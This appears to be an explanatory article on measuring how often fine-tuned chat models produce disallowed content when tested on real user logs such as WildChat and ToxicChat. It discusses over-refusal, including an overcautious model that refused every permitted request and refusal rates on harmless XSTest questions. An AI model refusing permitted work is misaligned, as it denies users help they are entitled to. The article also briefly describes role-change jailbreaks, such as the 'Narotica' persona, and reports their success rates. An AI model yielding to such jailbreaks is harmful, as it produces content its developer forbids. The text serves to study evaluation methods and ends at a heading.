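# Evaluating the safety of fine-tuned language models on real user prompts

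## How a user log becomes a safety rate

Evaluation on real user prompts measures how often a chat model produces content that its developer forbids. The evaluator takes messages that people have sent to a chatbot, gives them to the model under test, and counts the replies that break the developer's written safety policy. The result is usually a single percentage. Developers publish these percentages when they release a model, and outside researchers calculate their own from public conversation logs. OpenAI has published much of the work on this method, mostly evaluating its own models.

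### Why fine-tuned models need testing

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, so it can continue almost any text, including instructions for a crime. Fine-tuning then trains the model further to behave in a chosen way. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual fine-tuning sequence at OpenAI. First, the model learns to imitate example conversations. Then people rank alternative replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the chat model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

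In this sequence, the model learns the safety policy only indirectly, through examples and scores whose effects are hard to predict. Mu and colleagues trained one model on human rankings meant to teach it when to refuse, and it refused every permitted request in the test set because the rankings had too few cases in which refusing a harmless request came out near the bottom. Another of their models became safer during reinforcement learning even though its training data contained no safety examples; the researchers suspect that the data rewarded politeness. Either result would have been hard to predict by reading the training data, so testing is the way to find out how safe a fine-tuned model is.

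### The five steps

1. Collect a user log, a stored record of conversations between real users and a chat model.

2. Select prompts. The usual unit is a prefix, a logged conversation cut off after one of the user's messages. Evaluators who want a stress test pick prefixes that a moderation classifier (a model that scores text for categories such as hate or self-harm) scored as unsafe, which gives a flagged set, or conversations that earlier models answered badly, which gives a hard set. The alternative is a random sample of ordinary traffic, most of it harmless. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take this course: they draw user messages uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations and discard everything that came after each one.

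3. Generate responses. The tested model writes the next reply to each prefix, and the reply that the log records at that point plays no part. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe reply on one try and an unsafe one on the next. Mu and colleagues therefore drew five replies to each of 790 logged prompts and averaged the results.

4. Grade the responses. A grader, which is itself a language model or a classifier, judges whether each reply contains disallowed content, meaning output that the developer's policy forbids. Graders make mistakes, and these matter most when failures are rare.

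5. Compute a rate from the grader's verdicts.

The fourth step depends on whose policy the grader applies. Mu and colleagues' example policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and they call it incomplete. Other companies set different limits. For this reason, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) set aside OpenAI's list of categories when comparing models from four companies, and asked a grader to flag anything it considered misaligned. Two companies' published safety rates are therefore comparable only if the policy, grader and prompts are the same.

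### Unsafe prompts, unsafe responses and needless refusals

An unsafe prompt is a user message that asks for disallowed content, or that a classifier flags as asking for it. An unsafe response is a reply that contains such content. Models differ greatly in how often they answer unsafe prompts with unsafe responses. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports the number of conversations with flagged user messages and with flagged replies for several models. Llama-2-13B-chat, which had safety training, had 831 conversations with a flagged user message and 53 with a flagged reply. Vicuna-13B, which had no safety training, had 15,925 and 13,463.

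Unsafe replies can also follow messages that look harmless. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected publicly shared Grok conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.3% of the model's turns but only 4.0% of the users' turns, so some of the flagged replies presumably answered unflagged messages. Conversely, a model should answer some messages that look alarming. For example, a user may paste a hateful paragraph and ask the model to classify it, and the policy of Mu and colleagues can require the model to comply in such cases.

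The standard measure looks only at responses:

not-unsafe rate = 1 − (unsafe responses ÷ all responses)

OpenAI calls this metric not_unsafe, or, in the report accompanying its GPT-6 Astra model, the safe completion rate. Its weakness is that a program that answers every message with an apology scores 100%. The overcautious model described above responded to permitted requests in much the same way, and Mu and colleagues note that it achieved a "perfect" safety score.

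Hence the need for a second measure. Over-refusal means declining a request that the policy allows, and its rate has a different denominator:

over-refusal rate = refusals of permitted requests ÷ all responses to permitted requests

Mu and colleagues report the complement, the share of permitted requests that the model does not refuse. Human evaluators compared three of their models:

| Fine-tuning data | Not-unsafe rate | Permitted requests not refused | F1 score |
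|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8% |
| Helpfulness plus human safety rankings | 100.00% | 84.70% | 91.7% |
| Helpfulness plus automated scoring against written rules | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1% |

The second model is clearly better on the first measure, but it also refused about one permitted request in seven. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two rates a and b, 2ab ÷ (a + b). It is zero if either rate is zero, so a program that refuses every request scores zero. F1 gives the two rates equal weight, which is a judgement about how bad a needless refusal is compared with an unsafe reply. A developer of a tutoring app for children might reasonably weight them differently.

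The not-unsafe rate also depends on the mix of prompts. In the automated version of this test, 588 of the 1,338 prompts were permitted requests, and replies to these counted towards the rate. Permitted requests seldom draw out disallowed content, so adding more of them would raise the rate without any change in the model.

### The public logs

Much of the work outside the companies uses WildChat. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI collected it by hosting two chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. In return for free access to OpenAI's models, users accepted a pop-up that read "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." The first release holds about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, roughly half in English. It masks some personal details and replaces each user's internet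 address with a scrambled code, but keeps the country and state.

A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but most people can use only part of it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the public version contains 3.20 million conversations, after the removal of 1.54 million toxic ones from the full collection. Safety evaluators who use the public version therefore lose nearly a third of the material, and unsafe prompts are most likely to be in the part they lose. The data is also repetitive. After the researchers removed exact duplicates and overlap with the first release, about a million English conversations remained, and a filter for repeated phrasing discarded three quarters of these.

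WildChat's users are an unusual group. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with private logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat use looked most like that of Copilot's heaviest users. It also found large batches of identical templates for jobs such as translation, which suggests that software was sending requests through the free service. Casual users looking for a website, who make up a small part of Copilot traffic, hardly appear in WildChat. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) adds that nearly 95% of WildChat's users have only one conversation on record. That seems inconsistent with heavy use, but the log identifies people only by internet address, and one person can have many. The same paper notes that people may write different messages if they know strangers will read them, which is known as the observer effect. The log also excludes anyone unwilling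 to publish a conversation about, say, an illness or a crime.

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains one million conversations from a website that academic researchers ran between April and August 2023. Visitors could talk to one of 25 models or, in a section called Chatbot Arena, compare two side by side. The conversations came from about 210,000 IP addresses. Visitors consented by accepting the terms of use and did not register. Zheng and colleagues tried to remove conversations containing personal information but deliberately kept unsafe ones, and they attached the output of OpenAI's moderation tool to every message. The tool flagged about 5% of conversations, but the researchers expect the true share to be higher because they found many harmful messages it missed.

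Most visitors said they were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe the models with adversarial and explicit prompts early on. Some of the unsafe prompts in the log are therefore tests by amateurs, and people who wanted a recipe or help with a letter are less common than in ordinary use.

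*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is much smaller and more carefully labelled. It uses 10,166 opening messages that people sent to a public demonstration of Vicuna between 30 March and 12 April 2023. An automatic scorer set aside messages that were very probably harmless, and four researchers labelled the rest by hand. They judged 7.10% of the messages toxic, and 1.75% were jailbreaks, attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. The demonstration kept its users anonymous and carried a notice reserving the right to distribute their dialogue. The researchers removed the personal information they could identify, avoided sending the messages to outside labellers, and put the data behind a request form. More than 99% of the data is in English, and it includes only the first message of each conversation, so it cannot show conversations that become dangerous gradually. It also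 doesn't cover users of the big commercial services, as the paper acknowledges.

The 7.10% in ToxicChat is not comparable to the 5% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, because the first is a share of single messages, judged mostly by people, and the second is a share of whole conversations in which a classifier flagged at least one message.

Most newer logs handle consent differently, by collecting conversations that users made public through a share link. The ShareChat log of Yan and colleagues contains 142,808 such conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, dated April 2023 to October 2025. The researchers found the links through internet archives and used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details. The users were not writing for a research project, which removes one source of distortion, but they chose afterwards which conversations to share. OpenAI's moderation tool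 flagged 2.9% of user turns in ShareChat, compared with 6.05% in WildChat, possibly because people don't share conversations that embarrass them.

*sharetrawl* (2026) extends ShareChat to nine services and adds conversations every week. By 9 September 2026 it held 244,484 conversations, more than 100,000 of them from 2026. It keeps toxic replies, which makes it attractive for safety work. Its maintainers approve access by hand and delete conversations on request. Their labelling models flagged 6.15% of conversations, with misinformation by far the largest category, so this rate too measures something different from the others. The maintainers warn that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous."

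Two other recent collections do not come from share links. Arena-human-preference-140K contains conversations from 2025 in which Chatbot Arena users voted between models. *Bowling with ChatGPT* introduces InVivoGPT, a collection of personal ChatGPT histories gathered through the GDPR, the European data protection law. It includes only people with at least 100 conversations over 90 days, so it covers long-term users well but excludes light users.

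Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to identify which log a conversation came from using only the user's messages. With seven logs to choose from, it was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. It distinguished the first WildChat release from LMSYS-Chat-1M with 78.7% accuracy, and with 74.9% accuracy after the researchers matched the two on topic, task, length and pattern of follow-up. Evaluators therefore cannot correct for a log's peculiarities just by balancing its topics. The study did not measure safety rates, but it gives good reason to expect that the same model would score differently on different logs.

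### What private logs add

A company that runs a chatbot has its own recent traffic. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Such logs show what people ask now and include the web searches and other tools that current models use. OpenAI's graders can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. WildChat has little of this. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample from it, about 67% of conversations had two user messages or fewer, and 3% contained only a greeting. Account logins also let a company follow one person over months, as Hicke and Tomlinson did with Copilot.

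Private logs also have gaps. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, the coding product Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. The excluded conversations probably include some of the most sensitive ones. Companies generally cannot share private conversations, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement on the same data.

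### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator selects 1,000 prompts and generates five responses to each, 5,000 in all. The grader labels 150 of the responses unsafe. The not-unsafe rate is 1 − 150/5,000, or 97%.

The figure doesn't show how the 150 failures are spread across prompts. They might come from 30 prompts that the model answered badly all five times, or from 150 prompts that it answered badly once each. The first pattern suggests particular gaps in the training, while the second suggests occasional slips on almost any prompt. The spread also affects the margin of error, because five replies to one prompt provide less information than replies to five different prompts.

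The larger ambiguity lies in where the prompts came from. If the evaluator picked them because they looked dangerous, 97% means that the model gives way about three times in a hundred when someone asks for something like this. To get from there to a rate in ordinary use, one needs the share of such prompts in the traffic, q, the unsafe rate on them, d, and the unsafe rate on everything else, h:

overall unsafe rate = q × d + (1 − q) × h

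The test measures only d, the rate of unsafe responses to dangerous prompts, which is 3%. If q, the share of prompts that are dangerous, is 1% and the model never fails on other prompts, the overall rate is 0.01 × 0.03, or 30 unsafe responses per 100,000 prompts. If the model also fails on one in a thousand of the other prompts, they add 99 unsafe responses per 100,000, over three times as many as the dangerous prompts produce. A test made up only of dangerous prompts would miss all 99.

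If the evaluator drew the 1,000 prompts at random, the same 97% means 3,000 unsafe responses per 100,000, a hundred times the first estimate. If q, the share of prompts that are dangerous, is 1%, a model that complied with every dangerous request and behaved perfectly otherwise would score 99% on a random sample. If q is 7.1%, as a reading of ToxicChat might suggest, it would score 92.9%. A score of 97% on a random sample could therefore be worse than having no safeguards, or much better, depending on how often users make dangerous requests.

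## Testing on prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe

The quickest way to find dangerous prompts in a user log is to run a moderation classifier over it and keep the messages with high scores. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both tested models on such prompts from the WildChat log. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so the results are outdated, but the tests still show what this approach can and can't do.

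### The case for filtering

Unsafe prompts are rare. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) sampled prompts from OpenAI's service and found self-harm in 0.04% of them and hateful threats in 0.017%. At those rates, an evaluator would have to draw about 500,000 prompts at random to get 200 about self-harm, and nearly 1.2 million to get 200 with hateful threats.

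Filtering with a classifier makes unsafe prompts much quicker to find. Markov and colleagues labelled two sets of messages from OpenAI's traffic, one drawn at random and one chosen largely by a classifier's scores. About 3.4% of the random messages contained undesired content, compared with about 40% of the selected ones. The increase ranged from 10-fold for sexual content involving minors to 22-fold for hateful threats. It would probably have been larger if the second set had contained only high-scoring messages, but it also included some random ones and some on which the classifier was unsure.

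Testing on flagged prompts makes it easier to compare models. Suppose 1% of user prompts are unsafe, and a model fails on 3% of those and on no others. A test on 10,000 random prompts would produce about three failures, too few to distinguish this model from one that fails half as often. A test on 10,000 flagged prompts, 80% of them actually unsafe, would produce about 240 failures.

The other advantage is that outsiders can approximately repeat the test. Anyone can download WildChat, apply the same selection rule and run another model on the same prompts. The match is not exact because the companies' graders are not public, and OpenAI has sometimes selected prompts with an in-house classifier.

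### How a moderation classifier is built

The system that Markov and colleagues described in 2022 became OpenAI's public moderation tool, and the OpenAI tests below use that tool or a model built in the same way. The team first defined undesired content in five categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The definitions include exceptions, such as sex education and quoting a hateful statement in order to comment on it.

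The classifier is a small GPT language model. The team replaced its final layer, which would normally predict the next word, with eight small networks. Five score a message for the five categories, and the other three score it for the worst kinds of sexual, hateful and violent content. Each score runs from 0 to 1.

The team collected training data in repeated rounds. In each round, they scored a large random sample of real traffic with the current classifier and sent a selection to human labellers. They chose some messages at random, some for their high scores, and some for scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. They then retrained the classifier on the new labels. For categories with too few real examples, they had GPT-3 write artificial ones.

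A score becomes a flag when it passes a threshold, and the choice of threshold involves a trade-off between two quantities:

precision = unsafe messages flagged ÷ all messages flagged

recall = unsafe messages flagged ÷ all unsafe messages

Lowering the threshold flags more of the unsafe messages, which raises recall, but it usually flags more harmless ones too, which lowers precision. Markov and colleagues summarised a classifier's performance across all thresholds by plotting precision against recall and measuring the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. On public text they got 0.97 for sexual content but 0.61 for graphic violence. A flagged set therefore contains more mistakes in some categories than in others.

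Some of the classifier's mistakes are systematic. An early version gave the phrase "black women" a high score for hate. Another version did the same with "all immigrants", probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing those words were hateful. The team reduced the problem with 69,000 artificial examples but warned that the word "gay" could still raise the hate score. A flagged set may therefore include some prompts only because they mention a group that is often a target of abuse.

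### Two classifiers choose different prompts

*WILDCHAT* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) ran two classifiers over the whole log. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages, and Detoxify, an open-source alternative, flagged 8.12%. Both tools flagged 3.73% of messages and at least one flagged 10.46%, so they agreed on little more than a third of the messages that either flagged.

Zhao and colleagues read messages that only Detoxify or only OpenAI's tool had flagged, and found that most of them were toxic. The tools disagreed mainly because each missed toxic messages that the other caught, and less because of false alarms. OpenAI's tool flagged fewer than half of the messages that Detoxify flagged, so an evaluator who switched from one to the other would be testing models on a largely different set of prompts.

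ToxicChat allows a more direct check, because people decided which messages were toxic. Lin and colleagues ran four existing classifiers on it, using the recommended thresholds where there were any:

| Classifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 84.3% | 11.7% |
| Perspective (built for online comments) | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% |

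If a log contained 1,000 toxic messages, OpenAI's tool would flag 117 of them, along with about 22 harmless ones. The resulting test set would look good to a reader because five in six of its prompts would be toxic, but it would be missing 883 toxic prompts. HateBERT has the opposite fault, with precision so low that flagging every message would have done better.

Lin and colleagues attribute the poor results to the tools' training text, much of which came from social media. People ask chatbots questions and give them instructions rather than stating their views as they do on social media, and they can ask politely for something harmful. To test this explanation, Lin and colleagues trained the same small language model on each of six older datasets and on half of ToxicChat, about 5,000 messages. Training on a collection of toxic online comments gave a recall of 19%. Training on ToxicChat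 gave 69% and better precision, even though some of the older datasets were ten times larger.

OpenAI had seen the same thing in its own traffic. When Markov and colleagues trained a classifier only on public data, its area under the curve for self-harm in real prompts was 0.06. It rose to 0.62 after they added artificial examples and 60,000 labelled messages from the service. Classifiers have improved since 2023, so the recall of 11.7% doesn't describe current ones, but it does apply to roughly the generation of classifiers used to choose the prompts for the tests described next.

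### The "Rule Based Rewards" experiment

Mu and colleagues used flagged WildChat prompts to compare three fine-tuned versions of the same large model. They trained the first, which they call helpful-only, on examples and rankings that contained no unsafe requests. For the second, human annotators also rated four replies to each of several thousand safety-related prompts on a scale from 1 to 7. For the third, written rules replaced most of this human work.

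The rules consist of short statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a given reply, and reinforcement learning then uses the sum

total reward = reward-model score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where each φ is a probability and each w is a weight. (Some of the φ's are probabilities that the whole reply falls in a class such as "ideal".) The researchers set the weights using artificial replies whose correct ranking followed from the rules, so that a better reply would get a higher total than a worse one. They needed only 518 replies labelled by hand, which they used to refine the instructions to the language model.

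The researchers ran their in-house moderation classifier over WildChat and sampled 790 prompts that it flagged as unsafe. Each variant generated five replies to every prompt, or 3,950 in total, at temperature 1.0, at which a model samples words in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them. Three automatic graders scored the replies: the paper's own, which uses the same kind of statements as the training rules, the moderation classifier, and Meta's Llama Guard 2. The helpful-only model's not-unsafe rate ranged from 69% to 86% depending on the grader, but all three gave it a much lower rate than the other variants.

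The paper's own grader rated 69.3% of the helpful-only model's replies as not unsafe (about 1,211 unsafe replies), compared with 99.8% for the model with human safety data (about 7) and 96.0% for the rule-based one (about 157). The reported standard error for the first figure is 0.7 percentage points, which is what 3,950 independent replies would give. If the five replies to each prompt were always all safe or all unsafe, the error would be about 1.6 points, still much smaller than the gaps between the models.

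The model with human safety data does best on this measure, but Mu and colleagues also tested how often each model refused harmless requests. They used 198 questions from XSTest, a public set of harmless questions that sound alarming, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The helpful-only and rule-based models each refused 0.5% of them, and the model with human safety data refused 4.5%. The difference was greater on OpenAI's internal set of permitted requests, where the model with human safety data refused 15.6%, compared with 5.1% for the rule-based model and 2.2% for the helpful-only model.

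The F1 score, the harmonic mean introduced in the previous section, combines the two kinds of result. For the rule-based model on the public prompts it is 2 × 96.03 × 99.5 ÷ (96.03 + 99.5), or 97.7%. The paper gives F1 only for the internal prompts and the human evaluation, but the same formula works for the public ones:

| Model | Not-unsafe, flagged WildChat prompts | XSTest questions not refused | F1, public prompts | F1, internal prompts |
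|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 69.3% | 99.5% | 81.7% | 92.1% |
| Human safety data | 99.8% | 95.5% | 97.6% | 91.1% |
| Rule-based | 96.0% | 99.5% | 97.7% | 94.4% |

The rule-based model scores highest in both columns, but on the public prompts it leads the model with human safety data by only a tenth of a point, which is too little to be meaningful. The evidence for rules over human ratings therefore comes from the internal prompts, especially permitted requests close to the edge of the policy. The helpful-only model's standing changes even more between the two sets. It is second on the internal prompts but far behind on the public ones, because permitted requests lower the share of prohibited requests in the internal set. An F1 score thus depends on which two sets of prompts the evaluator pairs, so both are worth checking before accepting a ranking.

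### Two hundred prompts from every category

OpenAI (2024) used a different selection rule in the system card for o1, the report on safety tests that accompanied the model. WildChat comes with moderation scores in 11 categories. For each category, OpenAI took the 200 conversations whose last user message had the highest score, had GPT-4o and o1 reply, and graded the replies automatically. The not-unsafe rate was 0.945 for GPT-4o and 0.98 for o1.

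The rule weights every category equally, so each overall figure is the average of the 11 category scores. In the log, the categories are far from equally common. Zhao and colleagues report that 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged were sexual. Self-harm appeared in 0.05% of messages, or less than 1% of the flagged ones. In the o1 test, sexual content accounts for two of the 11 categories and self-harm for three.

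This changes the result because GPT-4o did worst on sexual content, scoring 0.865, with 27 unsafe replies out of 200. On threatening harassment it scored 0.995, with one unsafe reply. If the scores are weighted by the log instead, with sexual content at 88.5% and the rest divided equally among the other ten categories, GPT-4o falls from 0.945 to about 0.875 and o1 from 0.98 to about 0.95. Both models' unsafe rates more than double, though the replies are the same. These figures are still only a rough guide to how the models would do on WildChat's flagged messages, since the 200 most extreme prompts in a category are not typical of it.

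Taking an equal number of prompts from each category also selects a much larger share of the flagged prompts in some categories than in others. If last messages are flagged at similar rates to other messages, about 55,000 WildChat conversations end with a message flagged as sexual, and the top 200 are only the most extreme of these. About 500 end with a message flagged for self-harm, so the top 200 would include a large share of them. For a narrow category such as instructions for self-harm, the lowest-ranked few of the 200 may well be prompts that the classifier wouldn't normally flag.

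Quotas are still useful because a reply that encourages a suicidal user is much worse than an erotic story, and a developer needs to know about such replies even if the subject rarely comes up. A sample of 790 prompts drawn in proportion to WildChat's flagged messages would contain only about six or seven on self-harm. The category scores in the o1 card are therefore more useful than the average, which does not reflect what any group of users experiences.

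### Toxic and non-toxic prompts in the Claude 3 tests

Anthropic made a different use of the same log. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* describes a test on both the toxic and the non-toxic parts of WildChat, in which a good model refuses the toxic prompts and answers the others. Another language model judged whether each reply was a refusal. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* gives the figures:

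| Model | Toxic prompts refused | Non-toxic prompts refused | XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 90.0% | 6.6% | 33.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 93.6% | 8.8% | 36.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.0% | 11.9% | 8.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.4% | 11.0% | 1.7% |

Taking both flagged and ordinary prompts from one log is better than measuring safety with real messages and over-refusal with invented ones, because real and invented prompts can give opposite results for over-refusal. Claude 3 Haiku refused a third of the invented questions in XSTest, which would suggest an overcautious model, but it refused the fewest ordinary prompts of the four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern.

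However, the test counts refusals, and a reply can be safe without being a refusal. If a model answers a suicidal message with sympathy and advice to call a friend, the reply contains nothing disallowed, but a grader looking for refusals may mark it as a failure. Counting refusals also makes the prompt labels more important, since every refusal of a "toxic" prompt counts as correct. If the classifiers missed as many unsafe prompts as the ToxicChat results suggest, some of the 11% of "non-toxic" prompts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused may have warranted refusal.

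### How many flagged prompts deserve a refusal?

A check in Mu and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how often the label is wrong in the other direction. Researchers who knew the safety policy well decided how a model should respond to each prompt in a set that combined flagged WildChat prompts with the 198 harmless XSTest questions. The final set contained 283 prompts that the model should answer and 70 that it should refuse.

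Subtracting the XSTest questions leaves 283 − 198 = 85 flagged prompts that the model should have answered, compared with 70 that it should have refused. By the judgement of OpenAI's researchers, the model should therefore have answered about 55% of the flagged prompts. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the count leaves out prompts that call for a sympathetic refusal, as messages about self-harm often do.

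This result doesn't necessarily contradict ToxicChat, where 84% of the messages flagged by OpenAI's tool were toxic, because the two groups of labellers answered different questions. Lin and colleagues asked whether a message was toxic, while Mu and colleagues asked whether a model should decline it. Mu and colleagues' policy allows many requests that involve toxic material, such as translating a hateful text or writing a story in which a character commits suicide. A moderation classifier flags messages based on their subject and wording, without access to the chatbot's policy.

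The permitted requests in the mixture make the not-unsafe rates look better than they should. If the 790 test prompts contained the same share of permitted requests (55%), and the models never produced disallowed content in answer to those, all the failures would fall on the remaining 45% of prompts. The unsafe rate on those prompts would be about 9% for the rule-based model, rather than 4%, and 68% for the helpful-only model, rather than 31%. The order of the models would stay the same, but reading "96% not-unsafe" as the chance that the rule-based model turns down a dangerous request would understate its failure rate by a factor of about two.

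Better classifiers could only partly solve this, because people also disagree about what is unsafe. In *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), three annotators judged whether each of 1,725 prompts was harmful, and their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best remedy is probably to read the flagged prompts and remove the permitted ones, as Mu and colleagues did for their human check. This is slow but practical for a few hundred prompts.

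### Are the top-scoring prompts too easy?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, described the WildChat test as "The easiest real-world examples we could possibly find." The 200 highest-scoring messages score so high because their wording is blatant. Any model with safety training should recognise them at once, so a high pass rate is no great achievement. Mowshowitz added that the difference between 95% and 99% can still matter.

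Results in the same system card support the objection. GPT-4o scored 0.713 on OpenAI's own collection of challenging prompts, far below its 0.945 on WildChat. OpenAI (2025) repeated the WildChat test for GPT-4.5, which scored 0.98, the same as o1, but the test missed a difference in safety that appeared on other prompts. GPT-4.5 scored 0.85 on the challenging prompts, while o1 scored 0.92. GPT-4.5 also scored lower than o1 on two sets of deliberate attacks, with 0.51 against 0.63 on the first and 0.46 against 0.68 on the second.

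Prompts that a classifier easily recognises as unsafe can still test a chatbot's safety, because the chatbot may give an unsafe reply. GPT-4o did so for more than one in eight of the most blatantly sexual prompts. Many of WildChat's explicit messages are also jailbreaks, which people had copied from the internet. Zhao and colleagues counted 3,903 uses of one in which users tell the chatbot to become "Narotica", a character free of all restrictions. Its explicit language should make it easy for a classifier to flag, but the OpenAI models of the time gave a toxic reply in 62% of cases. Another jailbreak succeeded 71% of the time.

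By early 2025 the reply was much less convincing. When every new model scores about 0.98, the test can still catch a serious training failure, but it can't show which of two good models is safer. OpenAI has since switched to testing on conversations from its own traffic that earlier models handled badly, and in 2026 its researchers added random samples of ordinary conversations.

Mowshowitz argued that much of the o1 card described an earlier version of the model than the one OpenAI released. The OpenAI employee quoted in support was talking about the card's tests for dangerous capabilities, so it's unclear whether the 0.98 score on WildChat also came from an earlier version.

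### What the filter leaves out

Disguised requests are the largest known gap in what classifiers catch. In ToxicChat, OpenAI's tool caught only 10.5% of the jailbreaks. Rao and colleagues found that open-source classifiers handled direct requests fairly well but struggled with disguised ones, and did worse than GPT-4 on both. Markov and colleagues found that their own classifier was weak on misspellings and on words with spaces between the letters. People who disguise their requests are presumably more determined than average, so the prompts that classifiers miss are likely to be among the more dangerous ones.

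The o1 test can also miss unsafe conversations because it selected them by the score of the last user message alone. If a user sets up a violent scene over several messages and then types "go on, more detail", that last message is harmless by itself and would never be among the top 200. About 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one exchange. An evaluator could score the whole conversation instead, but that would also include conversations where the user has already moved on to something innocent.

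Classifiers may also miss more unsafe prompts in languages other than English. Only about 5% of the 2022 classifier's training examples were non-English, and Markov and colleagues said they had not rigorously tested it on non-English text. In WildChat, 47% of exchanges are not in English, including 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian. ToxicChat is almost entirely in English, so it can't be used to measure how much the tools miss in other languages. If recall is lower in Chinese, the flagged set will contain too few Chinese prompts, and the safety rate will mostly reflect how the model behaves in English.

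A classifier also misses unsafe prompts that fall outside its categories. The 11 categories in the o1 test all cover forms of harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and none covers advice on committing fraud or writing malware. OpenAI's collection of challenging prompts includes requests for help with non-violent crime, and GPT-4o scored 0.688 on them, its second-lowest result. So the WildChat test had no quota for one of GPT-4o's weakest areas.

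A filter on prompts also cannot find unsafe replies to harmless messages. Such replies may have been common in April and May 2023, when Zhao and colleagues found a higher share of toxic messages among the chatbot's replies than among users' prompts. This pattern changed after OpenAI updated its models that June.

Finally, using the same classifier to select prompts for both training and testing can leave the same gaps in both. Mu and colleagues used their moderation classifier to help collect the safety training prompts and the 790 test prompts. The two sets came from different sources, but any kind of request that the classifier misses would be rare in both, so the model would get little training on it and the test would rarely check it. Rao and colleagues labelled the real user prompts in their newer classifier's training data with OpenAI's moderation tool, so their classifier may have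 learned some of that tool's errors. They also included many artificial jailbreaks, whose labels did not depend on the tool in the same way.

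## Testing on conversations where earlier models failed

By 2025, OpenAI's models had almost stopped failing the company's standard test for disallowed content. OpenAI then collected conversations from its own traffic that its models had handled badly, and began testing each new model on this hard set, which it calls the Production Benchmarks. Nearly all public information about the set comes from OpenAI's system cards, which report scores for OpenAI's own models.

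### Why the older tests stopped being useful

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that recent models were close to perfect on the standard set and that the company would soon stop publishing those results. Adding known jailbreaks to the prompts made little difference. GPT-5's reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, still replied safely to between 99.5% and 99.9% of the prompts, depending on the category, compared with between 98.5% and 99.5% for its predecessor, o3.

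Scores this high are weak evidence about which model is safer. On a test of 1,000 prompts, a model that scores 99.5% fails five times and one that scores 99.8% fails twice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A harder set produces more failures, so real differences are easier to see.

Harder prompts can also better reflect how models fail in practice, where a user may never send a message that is alarming by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intention, though the whole conversation can make it clear. The o1 test would miss many such conversations because it selected on the last message alone. A collection of known failures can include them because someone only has to recognise that the reply is bad, even if the prompt doesn't look dangerous.

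### How OpenAI builds the set

OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks in 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks in its own browser, and used them again for GPT-5 that August. The conversations come from real use of OpenAI's products. They are in several languages, and most have many turns. OpenAI chose cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". This criterion is looser than breaking the safety policy, so the set probably includes some replies that were clumsy but did not break the policy.

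The test follows the steps described in the first section, with a language model as the grader. OpenAI's descriptions leave out how many conversations there are, which models' failures they record, how the company found those failures, and how often it replaces the conversations.

OpenAI has changed how it describes the set. In the GPT-5 card, it called the conversations "representative of production data", which a reader could take to mean typical. Since October 2025, OpenAI has warned that error rates on the set do not represent average production traffic, and the 2026 cards describe the conversations as representative of *challenging* examples. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave a disallowed reply to 5.2% of the hard prompts about sexual content. OpenAI forecast the same kind of failure in about 0.07% of turns in ordinary ChatGPT use, a rate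 more than 70 times lower.

### Grading the answer instead of the refusal

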